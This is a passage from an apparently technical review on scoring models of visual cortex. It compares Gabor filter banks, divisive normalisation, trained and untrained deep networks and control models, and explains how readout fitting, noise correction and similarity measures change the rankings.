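They also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the energy across orientations, which is high when one orientation dominates. This version was slightly less accurate overall but better at reproducing a finding from single neurons. The surround suppresses some cells most when its orientation matches the centre's, even if those cells prefer another orientation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that normalisation depends on orientation, but weaker evidence for any particular formula. It gives almost no information about the size of the pool, because the patterns had similar properties across the whole image.

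### Learning the pool from V1 recordings

Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, trained the pool weights. They used the same recordings of 166 macaque neurons as Cadena and colleagues. Each image stayed on the screen for 60 milliseconds, and the models predicted the number of spikes in a 60-millisecond window starting 40 milliseconds after the image appeared.

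Burg and colleagues' model begins with 32 filters, each 13 pixels (0.37 degrees) wide, whose shapes are learned in training. It sets negative outputs to zero, raises the rest to a power and divides them by a constant plus a weighted sum over all 32 filters. It averages the outputs over five by five pixels before computing the weighted sum, which makes the divisor less sensitive to the exact position of a stripe. The readout then selects filters and positions for each neuron. Burg and colleagues did not allow negative readout weights, so any suppression had to come from the division.

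They trained three other models on the same data: one without normalisation, one with equal pool weights, and a three-layer convolutional network. Each model's score is the average over its ten best training runs.

| Model | FEV | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 46.6% | 0% |
| Normalisation with equal pool weights | 48.9% | 41% |
| Normalisation with learned pool weights | 49.6% | 52% |
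| Three-layer network | 52.3% | 100% |

The last column depends on taking the model without normalisation as the zero point. Every difference between the models was statistically significant.

Pooling with equal weights produced 2.3 of the 3.0 percentage points that normalisation added. This is encouraging for a hand-specified baseline, which can easily include an equal-weight pool. However, the filters were learned, and the gain with Gabor filters could be larger or smaller. The network's remaining lead of 2.7 points must come from something other than this form of normalisation, and Burg and colleagues leave open what it is.

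Normalisation raises average FEV by only three points, but the models with and without it behave very differently. Burg and colleagues ran the mask experiment on their models by finding the Gabor patch that most excited each simulated neuron and adding a second patch at right angles to it. The mask reduced the response by at least 10% in about half of the neurons in the model with normalisation, almost none in the model without it, and a proportion in between in the three-layer network. Average FEV on natural images is therefore a poor test of whether a model normalises, and a simulated mask experiment is a useful addition.

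In the learned pool, filters with similar orientations normalised each other more strongly. Among filters with a clear preferred orientation, those within 45 degrees of the filter being normalised contributed 1.5 times as much to its divisor as the others did. When filters were grouped more narrowly by orientation, the most similar contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. Earlier experiments, mostly in cats and with simple gratings, had found suppression that depended little on orientation. Burg and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the species or the use of natural images. The exponents averaged 1.61.

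Fang and colleagues tuned the contribution of neighbouring positions and kept equal weights within a position, while Burg and colleagues found tuning within the receptive field. Burg and colleagues could learn little about the surround from their recordings, because the images faded out between one and two degrees and they expected surround effects to begin only near the end of the counting window, too late to change the spike counts much. Extending the pool past 0.77 degrees made their predictions worse. A baseline for large images may therefore need tuned weights both within the receptive field and across neighbouring positions.

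Burg and colleagues' model learns its filters, exponents, semi-saturation constants and pool weights from neural responses, so it is not a fixed baseline. If a network trained to classify photographs scores below 49.6% on these neurons with only its readout fitted, the reason may simply be that its features were not fitted to them.

### Where the constants come from

Published values of σ are usually in units of grating contrast, so they apply only if the bank's drives are in the same units. The model behaves like a plain energy bank if σ is far too large, and its responses saturate for almost every image if σ is far too small.

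Another way to set σ is to use natural images instead of brain data. Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, looked for the value that made the normalised responses as statistically independent as possible, based on the theory that early vision removes redundancy from images. The best single constant left substantial dependence between the responses, because contrast varies too widely across natural images for one constant to handle. Letting σ follow the recent contrast brought the result close to the optimum, and V1 neurons show similar shifts.

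Neurons have little chance to adapt to any one image in a rapid, random sequence, so a single σ is reasonable for recordings like those of Cadena and colleagues. A single σ is less appropriate for films or for eye movements across a scene.

*Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (Lian and Burkitt, 2025) derives both the filters and the saturation from images. The model reconstructs small patches of natural photographs from the activity of its units and feeds the reconstruction error back into those units. The trained units resembled V1 simple cells, and their responses saturated with contrast without an explicit division. Lian and Burkitt contrast these learned filters with those in standard normalisation models, which researchers normally set by hand.

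Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that one pool can serve every neuron. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* starts from the observation that a non-preferred pattern suppresses some neurons and adds to the response of others. A bank can allow for this by giving the readout both raw and normalised energies, but this doubles the number of weights to fit. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* points to recent models in which the pool changes with the task and the context. Neither a baseline nor an ordinary network can include such changes if its only input is the image.

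### From fixed to fitted

These models differ in how much the researcher fits and to what data, and this determines what a network's lead over them means.

| What the researcher fits, besides any readout | Example | What a network's lead suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The V1-like model of Pinto and colleagues | The network's features contain useful information that the hand-specified model lacks |
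| Constants or filters, using images alone | Sinz and Bethge; Lian and Burkitt | The network has something beyond adaptation to the statistics of images |
| A few constants, using brain responses | Fang and colleagues | This form of normalisation is incomplete, even with well-chosen constants |
| Filters, pool and constants, using brain responses | Burg and colleagues | The network's architecture captures something more, if it had the same training data |

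Burg and colleagues mention intermediate models of human perception, which keep a predefined Gabor bank and fit only how sharply the normalisation pool is tuned to orientation. Fitting such a model tests a claim about the pool without changing the theory of the filters.

Fitting more of the baseline's parameters to the data makes it harder to beat, but also makes its score weaker evidence about V1 theory. A high score for a fully fixed model is good evidence for the theory, because nobody adjusted its features to the data. If a fully fitted model ties with a network trained on the same neurons, the network's extra layers may add nothing beyond what normalisation can do. Burg and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained both models on the same responses, and the network's higher score showed that normalisation was not enough.

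Constants fitted to brain responses also may not hold for other images. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model* tested this by choosing the parameters using controlled patterns and then predicting responses to 35 objects. The model, which has other stages besides normalisation, explained 65% of the explainable variance in V1, 72% in V2, 69% in V3 and 59% in the later area hV4. These figures were lower than those for the controlled patterns.

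## Fitting and scoring the baseline and the network on equal terms

A Gabor bank and a network layer both turn an image into a list of numbers, so a researcher can score them with the same procedure. The researcher splits the images, matches the image scale, extracts the features, fits a regularised readout, chooses the network layer using validation data, tests on new images, and corrects for noise. Cadena and colleagues used this kind of procedure to compare four models of their 166 V1 neurons. Later papers reanalysed the same recordings, and their scores show how much the details of fitting can change a ranking.

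### Images, scale and features

Researchers fit the readout weights on the training images, use the validation images to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, and compute the final score on the test images. Cadena and colleagues used 4,640 images for training, 1,160 for validation and 1,450 for testing, with the same split for every model. If the models had been tested on different images, part of the difference in their scores could have come from one set being easier to predict.

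Related images should stay in the same set. A purely random split can put a photograph in the training set and one of its textures in the test set, and a flexible model could then score higher on the test set because the two images are similar.

Researchers who search through many models may also need to hold out subjects. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes such a search with human brain scans. The correlation between a Gabor bank with divisive normalisation and people's responses was 0.451 for the people used in the search and 0.395 for two held-out people. The paper's own model also scored lower on the held-out pair. Because the baseline fell too, the paper attributes the drop to differences between people. Without a baseline, the drop could have looked like overfitting.

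The next step is to give each model the images at a suitable scale. VGG-19 takes images 224 pixels wide, which would span 6.4 degrees at Cadena and colleagues' 35 pixels per degree. Of the scales they tried, this one gave the best score, at layer conv3_1, whose units have receptive fields about 0.68 degrees wide. An earlier layer came close to that score on the smaller images. Zhang, Lee and colleagues also used VGG-19, in *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, and got worse results when they did not shrink their images. Scale is therefore a setting to choose on validation data, for both the baseline and the network.

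Researchers who standardise the extracted features should compute the means and variances from the training images alone, because statistics computed on all the images would pass information about the test set to the model.

### The readout

Ridge regression is the most common way to fit a readout with many features. For one neuron, let yᵢ be the response to image i and zᵢⱼ the value of feature j for that image. Ridge regression finds the constant b and the weights w that minimise

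Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the training images. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more features than images. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares weight by N/(N + λ), where N is the number of training images. With 4,640 images, a λ of 4,640 would halve every weight.

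Features in a Gabor bank are correlated because neighbouring filters overlap. Ridge regression tends to spread the weight over similar filters, while LASSO, which penalises |wⱼ| instead of wⱼ², tends to keep one and drop the rest.

Cadena and colleagues used a LASSO penalty for both the Gabor bank and VGG-19. They used a Poisson loss instead of squared error. This loss treats the spike count as random with a variance equal to its mean, so an error of two spikes adds less to the loss when the expected count is high. For VGG-19 they added two penalties, one favouring weights that vary smoothly across the image and the other favouring the use of few feature maps for each neuron (a feature map is the output of one filter at every position). They left both out for the Gabor bank because these penalties mainly make the weights easier to interpret.

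For a fair comparison, each model should get its own λ, chosen by the same rule after trying a comparable number of values. The best λ depends on the number of features, their correlations and their scale, so a value tuned for one model can make another predict poorly. For VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues tried four values for each of the three penalties, or 64 combinations, separately for every neuron.

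Zhang and colleagues were stricter and matched the number of parameters. They recorded from about 2,100 neurons in two macaques while showing up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, and fitted a separate small convolutional network to each neuron. They compared an 883-parameter network with a quadratic regression model of the same size, and a 393-parameter network with a 401-parameter linear model. The convolutional networks predicted better, especially for neurons that preferred complex patterns to plain bars and gratings. This is good evidence that the networks' structure helped, because they had no more parameters than the models they were compared with.

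It is weaker evidence against Gabor banks, because the Gabor models were neither fixed baselines nor models with thousands of features. They used at most three simple or complex cells per neuron, with filter position, orientation and size fitted to that neuron's responses. Equal parameter counts would also be hard to arrange for a bank and a pretrained network, and they are less necessary when the penalty is well tuned. The VGG-19 readout has 25,601 parameters per neuron, but 20 of the 256 feature maps held 82% of the readout's energy, and a fifth of the images was enough for full performance.

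### Choosing the layer

If the best of a network's many layers is chosen by test score, that score will slightly overstate how good the layer is. If 16 layers were equally good and their test scores differed only through independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 points too high. Real layers are scored on the same test images and neurons, which makes their errors similar and the bias smaller. Choosing the layer on validation images removes this bias.

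Cadena and colleagues did this for the Gabor bank and for the depth of the network they trained on the neurons' responses, but they report their comparison of VGG-19's 16 layers on the test images. If they also used that comparison to choose conv3_1, VGG-19 had a small advantage over the other models, though probably one much smaller than its six-point lead over the Gabor bank.

### Correcting for noise

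The fraction of explainable variance explained, in the form Cadena and colleagues use, is

FEV = 1 − [(1/N) Σ (y − ŷ)² − σ²] / [Var(y) − σ²]

Here y is an observed spike count, ŷ is the model's prediction, and N is the number of observations in the test set. The noise variance σ² is the variance of the responses to repeated presentations of the same image, averaged over images. The denominator is the variance due to the stimulus, and the numerator is the part of that variance the model does not explain. If y is an average over R presentations, σ² is replaced by σ²/R in both the numerator and the denominator.

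A perfect model still cannot predict the noise, so its mean squared error is σ² and its FEV is 1. A model that always predicts the neuron's mean response has an FEV of 0, and a worse model has a negative FEV.

On average, 28.5% of the variance of these neurons was explainable. For a neuron with exactly that share, an FEV of 45.6% means the model explains 13.0% of the total variance, and an FEV of 51.6% means it explains 14.7%. The six-point lead after correction is therefore a lead of 1.7 points in total variance explained.

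The correction is less reliable for noisy neurons, because errors in σ² have a larger effect when the denominator is small. If a model's true FEV is 50%, overestimating σ² by just under 2% raises the estimate to about 56% for a neuron with 15% explainable variance, but only to about 51% for one with 50%. Cadena and colleagues had only two repetitions per image in one monkey and four in the other, which makes σ² hard to estimate. They excluded neurons with less than 15% explainable variance, leaving 166 of 262. The baseline and the network must be scored on the same neurons, since dropping noisy or unresponsive ones changes the average for both.

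Zhang and colleagues, among others, instead report a noise-corrected squared correlation, which ignores errors in the size of the response. If a model gets the pattern across images exactly right but predicts variations twice as large as the real ones, its corrected correlation is 1 and its FEV is 0. The two kinds of score therefore can't be compared in the same table. The names can also mislead, because *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* calls FEV "FEVE" and uses "FEV" for the share of variance that is explainable.

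### The comparison on 166 neurons

Cadena and colleagues compared two classical models with two networks. The linear-nonlinear model, a rough description of a simple cell, applies one linear filter to the pixels and passes the result through an exponential. The three-layer network learned all its filters from the neural responses. VGG-19 had already learned its filters from photographs, and only the readout and a rescaling of the feature maps were fitted to the neural responses.

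| Model | Readout parameters per neuron | FEV |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 1,601 | 16.3% |
| Gabor filter bank | 5,545 | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 867 | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, layer conv3_1 | 25,601 | 51.6% |

All the differences were statistically significant across the 166 neurons. The choice of baseline greatly changes how large VGG-19's advantage looks. VGG-19 beats the linear-nonlinear model by 35.3 points and appears to triple the explained variance. But the Gabor bank accounts for 29.3 of those points, or 83%, with filters that were not trained on photographs. The remaining 6.0 points are a better measure of what object-recognition training adds to the classical account.

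No obvious type of cell accounts for those six points. Cadena and colleagues showed Gabor patches to their fitted network to classify each neuron as more simple or more complex, and to measure how sharply it was tuned to orientation. The Gabor bank improved predictions most for complex and sharply tuned cells, as the energy model would suggest, but neither property predicted how much the networks improved on the bank. The team suggested that the computation missing from the bank is generic, and named divisive normalisation as a candidate.

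Unlike the Gabor bank, VGG-19 was also connected to the stimuli. The photographs came from ImageNet, the collection used to train VGG-19, and the textures matched the statistics of VGG-19's features. This connection gave the network no information about the neurons, and its scores were similar for photographs and textures. Using images from an unrelated source would still make the comparison fairer.

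These results are from 2019, and the networks have since improved. Burg and colleagues retrained the three-layer network in 2021 with a wider search over penalties and raised its score from 49.8% to 52.3%. In 2025, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reported 56% on the same neurons for a network with two convolutional layers, and found no gain from using four. Cadena and colleagues had concluded that the best models need at least four nonlinear steps, so there now seems to be less reason to think of V1 as deep. The case against the Gabor bank looks stronger, because the networks' lead over it has grown from 6.0 to about 10 points. But this Gabor bank did not get the same attention in the papers that improved the networks, so some of that growth may reflect better tuning of the networks alone.

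### How procedure decides the ranking

Several of the published scores would have put the Gabor bank ahead of a network. The next table compares them with its 45.6%.

| Network and procedure | FEV | Lead over the Gabor bank, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 conv3_1, all three penalties | 51.6% | +6.0 |
| VGG-19 conv3_1, factorised readout | 45.5% | −0.1 |
| VGG-19 conv3_1, no penalties | 33% | −12.6 |
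| VGG-19, first layer | 31% | −14.6 |
| One-layer network trained on the neurons, 2019 | 34.5% | −11.1 |
| Similar one-layer network, 2021 | 46.6% | +1.0 |

Removing all three penalties lowers VGG-19's score by over 18 points, even though its features stay the same. Removing only LASSO lowers it by about three points, and removing only one of the other two lowers it by about one. A researcher who fitted the Gabor bank carefully and VGG-19 without penalties would have concluded that V1 is a bank of Gabor filters. The opposite mistake, fitting the network carefully and the Gabor bank poorly, is easier to make in practice because the researcher usually cares more about the network.

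Like V1, VGG-19's first layer comes early in its hierarchy and contains edge detectors. But its filters are only three pixels wide, or 0.09 degrees at this scale, and a single layer of them can't produce a large oriented receptive field. Its score of 31% is therefore weak evidence about whether the network as a whole contains V1-like features.

The factorised readout assigns each neuron one map of positions and one list of feature weights, and multiplies the two. This greatly reduces the number of parameters, and the three-layer network also uses it. It lowers VGG-19's score by about six points, enough to eliminate its lead. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the network trained on the neurons could learn features that suit this readout, while VGG-19's features were already fixed. Using one readout for every model may therefore seem fair but favour the models that can adapt to it. Fixed baselines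 can't adapt either, so they face the same disadvantage as VGG-19. A reasonable solution is to try each readout on every model and choose between them using performance on the validation images.

### One layer at 34.5% and at 46.6%

The last two rows of the table are the most puzzling, because the networks are very similar but their scores differ by 12.1 points, twice the margin between VGG-19 and the Gabor bank. Both networks have one layer of 32 filters, each 13 pixels wide, followed by a factorised readout and a fitted output curve. They also use the same neurons and image split.

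The methods of Cadena and colleagues and Burg and colleagues differ in three main ways. Cadena and colleagues passed the filter outputs through an exponential linear unit, which allows limited negative values. Burg and colleagues set negative outputs to zero, did not allow negative readout weights, and tried 1,000 random combinations of penalty strengths.

No published experiment on these neurons separates the effects of the three changes. Burg and colleagues gave the three-layer network a similar search without changing its units or restricting its readout, and it gained only 2.5 points. The one-layer network may have gained more because tuning matters more for it, or because the zero threshold helped. Zhang and colleagues found in their own recordings that a threshold was one of the two most important components of a convolutional network. The Gabor bank beats a learned layer by 11.1 points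 in the earlier version and loses to it by 1.0 in the later one, which is good reason to distrust any conclusion about learned filters that rests on a single fit.

*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* provides another example, testing networks of one to four layers on 14,504 neurons in mouse V1. With one layer, its network scored 61% and a standard competition model scored 37%. With four layers, the scores were 73% and 68%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the readout, which takes each neuron's response from a single position in the competition model but pools over an area in the paper's own network. A restrictive readout can therefore exaggerate the benefit of depth.

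The same paper's Gabor model explained 21% in mice, less than the 31% its linear-nonlinear model explained. In monkeys, Cadena and colleagues found that the Gabor model did much better than the linear-nonlinear model. Species may be part of the reason, but the two Gabor models also have little in common. The mouse version uses one filter per neuron, on images at half the resolution, while the monkey version combines thousands of features. A paper that describes its baseline only as "a Gabor model" therefore omits most of what determines the score.

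### Similarity measures that fit nothing

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common way to compare representations without a readout, correlates the distances between images in the model with those in the brain. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used 62 images (1,891 pairs) in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021). They estimated the noise limit from how well the brain distances agreed across people.

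Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar way. First subtract each feature's mean over the images. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the model's feature vectors for images i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the brain responses. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with all sums over every pair i, j. The score is 1 when the two sets of dot products are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

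When RSA has no weights to fit, there is no λ to tune and no overfitting to the brain data. But the score then depends on the proportion of units devoted to each feature. Storrs and colleagues describe two hypothetical networks that have learned the same oriented filters, one with equal numbers for each orientation and the other with most of its units devoted to a single orientation. A flexible readout could give both networks the same score, but RSA without fitted weights would give them different scores.

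This matters for a Gabor bank because its proportions of small and large filters are often a matter of convenience. In Cadena and colleagues' bank, the smallest filters supply 47% of the features and the largest 21%, only because more small filters fit into the image. If every feature has unit variance, the smallest filters also supply 47% of the average squared distance. If the features keep their raw values, the energies of the largest filters can dominate the distance. Neither weighting is part of the theory of V1, so a low RSA score for the bank may reflect its spacing or scaling.

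Storrs and colleagues measured how much the proportions matter by fitting weights to the main components of each network layer, then testing on other images and people. In a high-level visual area, fitting raised the explained variance by 124%, while training the networks to recognise objects raised it by 57%. Fitting also helped trained networks more than untrained ones, so it changes the margin between them as well as their scores. They recommend unfitted scores for claims about how common each feature is in the brain, and fitted scores for claims about how complex the features are.

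Feature scaling can change which model scores higher. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that a network with random weights resembled human V1 more closely than a trained one, by 0.034 in correlation after removing the effect of pixel similarity. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) repeats this kind of comparison with raw and standardised features. On images blurred until only coarse detail remained, the untrained network led by 0.033 with raw features and by 0.004 with standardised ones. When the coarse detail was removed instead, the trained network led with both types of features. An RSA comparison with a Gabor bank should therefore report both versions, and a lead that appears in only one should be considered unproven.

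### The baseline-corrected score

A margin in points is hard to compare across data sets, because some neurons are easier to predict than others. The baseline-corrected score expresses a model's gain over the baseline as a share of the gain made by a chosen best model:

corrected score = (model − baseline) / (best model − baseline)

In the results Burg and colleagues reported, their normalisation model (49.6%) closes this share of the gap between the baseline, their one-layer network, and the best model, their three-layer network (52.3%). The share depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

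| Baseline | Baseline FEV | Corrected score, best model at 52.3% | Corrected score, best model at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 46.6% | 53% | 32% |
| Gabor filter bank | 45.6% | 60% | 38% |
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% | 92% | 84% |

Burg and colleagues give 52% for the first case, and the difference is due to rounding. The same normalisation model scores 92% with the weakest baseline, which makes it seem a nearly complete model of V1, and 32% with the strongest, which puts it about a third of the way from that baseline to the best network of 2025. Corrected scores from different papers are comparable only if both the baseline and the best model are the same.

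The score also becomes unstable when the baseline and the best model are close. If each of the three FEVs has an independent error of one point, the corrected score has a standard error of about

(1/D) · √(1 + S² + (1 − S)²)

where D is the gap between the best model and the baseline in points, and S is the corrected score as a fraction. With the linear-nonlinear model as the baseline, D is 36.0 and the error is about 4 percentage points. With the one-layer network, D is 5.7 and the error is about 21. With a gap of one point it would exceed 100, and the score would be meaningless.

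Burg and colleagues report a much narrower interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. It covers the variation between training runs on one set of neurons and images. A new sample of either could shift the score further, though the shift would partly cancel if all three models' scores rose or fell together. To estimate this variation, a researcher can resample the neurons and test images many times and recompute the whole ratio each time. The researcher should compute the ratio from averages over neurons, because single neurons often have a gap close to zero, and a few of them can dominate an average of ratios.

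A negative gap, where the baseline scores higher than the best model, causes a different error. Suppose someone took the unregularised VGG-19, at 33%, as the best model and the Gabor bank as the baseline. VGG-19's first layer, at 31%, would get a corrected score of 116%, even though both VGG-19 scores are far below the baseline. Reporting the three FEVs beside the corrected score makes this error easy to spot.

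## Choosing other control models to run beside the baseline

On Cadena and colleagues' 166 macaque neurons, VGG-19 scored 6.0 points higher than the Gabor bank. Training on photographs is one possible reason, but VGG-19 also has more than four times as many features, and they come from its fifth convolutional layer, whereas the bank has a single stage of filters. A control model shares some of these properties with VGG-19 and lacks others, so its score helps show which of them produced the lead.

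### Pixels, contrast and random projections

The simplest control uses raw pixels as features. The readout fits one linear filter per neuron, which tests whether a weighted sum of brightness values is enough to predict the neuron's response. If a network predicts no better than pixels, its extra stages have not improved the prediction. Cadena and colleagues' linear-nonlinear model, the weakest in their comparison, is this control with an output nonlinearity added.

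A weighted sum of pixels can't measure contrast, because swapping light and dark reverses the sum but leaves the contrast unchanged. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) therefore used a control with two maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast. The data were V1 scans of three people who viewed 720 photographs. Averaging each map over the whole image gave two features, which predicted voxel responses with a median correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the 32 first-layer features of a small trained network. On an eight-by-eight grid, the control's 128 features scored 0.111, compared with 0.088 for the network's 2,048.

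Pixels and a Gabor bank scored at most 0.021 in the same test. If those had been the only baselines, the network would have looked like a fair model of V1. But the Gabor bank was weak because it had 12 filters and used absolute responses instead of energy.

A random projection multiplies the pixels by random weights and adds up the products. It adds no information to the pixels, so it mainly tests the effect of compressing an image into a given number of features. Random Fourier features shift each projection by a random amount and take the cosine, which makes them nonlinear. They test whether any large collection of nonlinear features would predict the responses as well as the network does.

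*Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (Conwell, Mayo and colleagues, 2021) tested random Fourier features against responses in mouse visual cortex. The best of 600 draws of 4,096 features had an average correlation of −0.014 with the neurons' responses, compared with 0.07 for a Gabor bank and 0.184 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on photographs.

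### Hand-built models with more structure

GIST, a coarse summary of oriented filter outputs, tests whether the overall layout of a scene is enough to match a network's score. If GIST ties with the network, the network's predictions may need only a rough record of which orientations and scales appear in each part of the image. Conwell and colleagues' version, which compresses the Gabor responses into their principal components, predicted single neurons slightly less well than the Gabor bank (0.06 against 0.07) but scored higher under RSA (0.25 against 0.20).

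HMAX is a layered model of object recognition in which layers that match patterns alternate with layers that add tolerance to shifts. Its first stage, S1, is a Gabor bank. Each unit in the next stage, C1, takes the maximum over S1 units with the same orientation at neighbouring positions and scales. S2 units compare the C1 pattern with stored image patches, and C2 units take the maximum S2 response over the whole image. Comparing a network with HMAX tests whether depth and tolerance to shifts are enough to match the network's score without training on a task, although the stored patches usually come from photographs.

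Its stages can also be scored separately. In *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, C1 responses improved the fit to macaque neurons that respond to bodies. The researchers then tested the layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 to see whether greater depth would improve the fit further.

Wavelet scattering is a cascade of fixed filters. With ψ₁ and ψ₂ as wavelets (filters much like Gabors) and φ as a blur, the outputs of its first two stages are

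S₁ = |I ⊗ ψ₁| ⊗ φ

S₂ = ||I ⊗ ψ₁| ⊗ ψ₂| ⊗ φ

A scattering transform takes the magnitude of each quadrature pair's output, which is the square root of its energy. Its first-order output, S₁, is therefore a blurred map of the square root of the Gabor bank's energy. The second-order output, S₂, applies a second filter bank to the map before it is blurred, so it can detect where a patch of fine stripes begins or ends. If scattering matches a trained network, repeated filtering is enough to explain the network's lead over the Gabor bank, without learned weights.

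Portilla–Simoncelli statistics describe the texture of an image. They are computed by filtering the image at several orientations and scales, then measuring how strongly the outputs vary together across orientations, scales and neighbouring positions. They also include simple statistics of the pixel values, such as variance and skewness. These features are a natural control for V2, where neurons respond to texture. A network that scores the same as these features may be responding to the texture of objects rather than their shape.

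### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same depth, pooling, nonlinearities and number of features as the trained one but random weights, so a difference in score comes from the weights. If the two tie, training added nothing that the score measures. If the untrained network also beats the Gabor bank, at least some of the trained network's margin over the bank comes from its architecture.

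Random weights can be set up in several ways, and the choice can affect the result. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by a stored mean and variance. Leutenegger tested one untrained network with default values and another with values measured on images. In one person's V1, their scores differed by 0.047 under RSA but by only 0.002 under ridge regression. Measuring the values on images is also a mild form of training, since it adapts the network to image statistics.

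One set of random weights may score well by chance, so researchers should average over several. The best layer may also differ between a trained network and its untrained version. *THINGSvision* (a software toolbox for extracting network features) compared random networks with higher visual cortex and found no consistent ranking, but it used only each network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers might have given a different result. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* takes the safer approach of comparing AlexNet and VGG-19 with their untrained versions at every layer and correcting for the number of tests.

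The best-known case for random weights is *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate the patches). They widened the last layer of each by orders of magnitude, then fitted linear readouts to neurons in two areas of macaque ventral visual cortex, V4 and inferotemporal cortex (IT), and to human fMRI responses.

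Widening helped all three at least a little, and the convolutional networks far more. In macaque IT, some of them rivalled an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In humans, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in higher ventral areas.

Kazemian and colleagues then removed parts of the convolutional design. Without the step that sets negative responses to zero, scores fell sharply and widening the model no longer raised them. Scores also fell when they shuffled the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a patch. This is good evidence that local filters and a nonlinearity account for much of the model's score.

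Comparisons between wide untrained networks and AlexNet are weaker evidence that training is unnecessary, because the architectures differ. Measuring the effect of training would require training the wide network itself. AlexNet is also a modest target, because it classifies only about 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and Schrimpf and colleagues found that brain scores rose with accuracy up to about 70%.

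Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an evolutionary search to find architectures that resemble the brain. With random weights, the selected networks scored higher than networks trained to classify images, under both regression and RSA. But the search selected architectures by their brain scores, so it fitted the design to brain data even though the weights stayed random. Such a network can show what an architecture is capable of, but it can't serve as a fixed baseline.

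### Evidence that training helps

In most direct comparisons in primates, trained networks predict neural responses better than untrained ones, especially beyond the early areas. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), trained models predicted macaque IT with an average correlation of 0.355 and untrained ones with 0.162. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) compares the two on electrode recordings from people. The trained networks predicted better at all 278 electrodes in the comparison, by 0.107 on average. These networks included language models as well as vision models, so the average does not measure the effect of visual training alone.

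Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, narrowed down what training has to change. Their 11-layer network is related to wavelet scattering. Each layer applies fixed wavelets, sets negative outputs to zero, and mixes the maps with learnable weights. An unsupervised procedure set these weights to the principal components of the layer's responses to photographs.

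Using only 1,000 photographs, this procedure produced much better predictions of the human ventral visual cortex than random mixing weights did. Training the network further to classify the same photographs improved predictions again in the later layers. The wavelets were identical in every version, so the improvement must come from how the network combines edges, not from better edge detectors. Bonner also co-wrote the paper on wide random networks. Its result is compatible with this one, because an architecture can do well with random weights and better with learned ones.

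A test of one known property can be more informative than an average score. Macaque V2 neurons respond more to natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies, while V1 neurons respond about equally to both. In *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) looked for this difference in AlexNet, using textures generated from Portilla–Simoncelli statistics. They measured it by dividing the difference between a unit's responses to texture and noise by the sum of those responses.

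| | First layer or V1 | Second layer or V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque neurons | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| Trained network | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Random weights in the second layer only | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Architecture alone produced almost no preference for texture. Trained filters in the first layer produced some, but most of the preference required trained weights in both layers. Adding a control with a Gabor bank followed by random weights would show whether the first layer needs learned filters or only oriented ones.

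### The dispute over V1

There is less agreement about V1. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the untrained network scored 0.053 under RSA and the trained one scored 0.022. A single brightness value per image scored 0.054. Leutenegger, who also wrote that paper, has since added a note saying that the paper's central result is not robust.

The follow-up varied the distance measure as well as the scaling. Of its 28 distinct analyses of the original data, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. With ridge regression, the trained network scored 0.021 to 0.045 higher at every grid size. It also scored higher for all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs.

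Leutenegger traced the untrained network's advantage to response strength. Photographs with more contrast energy tend to drive the whole of V1 more strongly. If the analysis leaves each voxel's average response in the data, two photographs that evoke strong responses count as similar whatever they show. The untrained network's distances depended on response strength more than the trained network's did, so they matched the brain's distances better. In the second dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116 with unscaled responses, but trailed by 0.009 after the effect of response strength was removed from both the brain and the model distances.

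The ridge results suggest that training helps in V1, but the evidence is limited. The trained network was small, and its training images were 32 pixels wide. Both networks also scored below the control with two maps, and in the second dataset they reached only 10% to 15% of a conservative estimate of the noise limit. A comparison between better models of V1 could give a different result.

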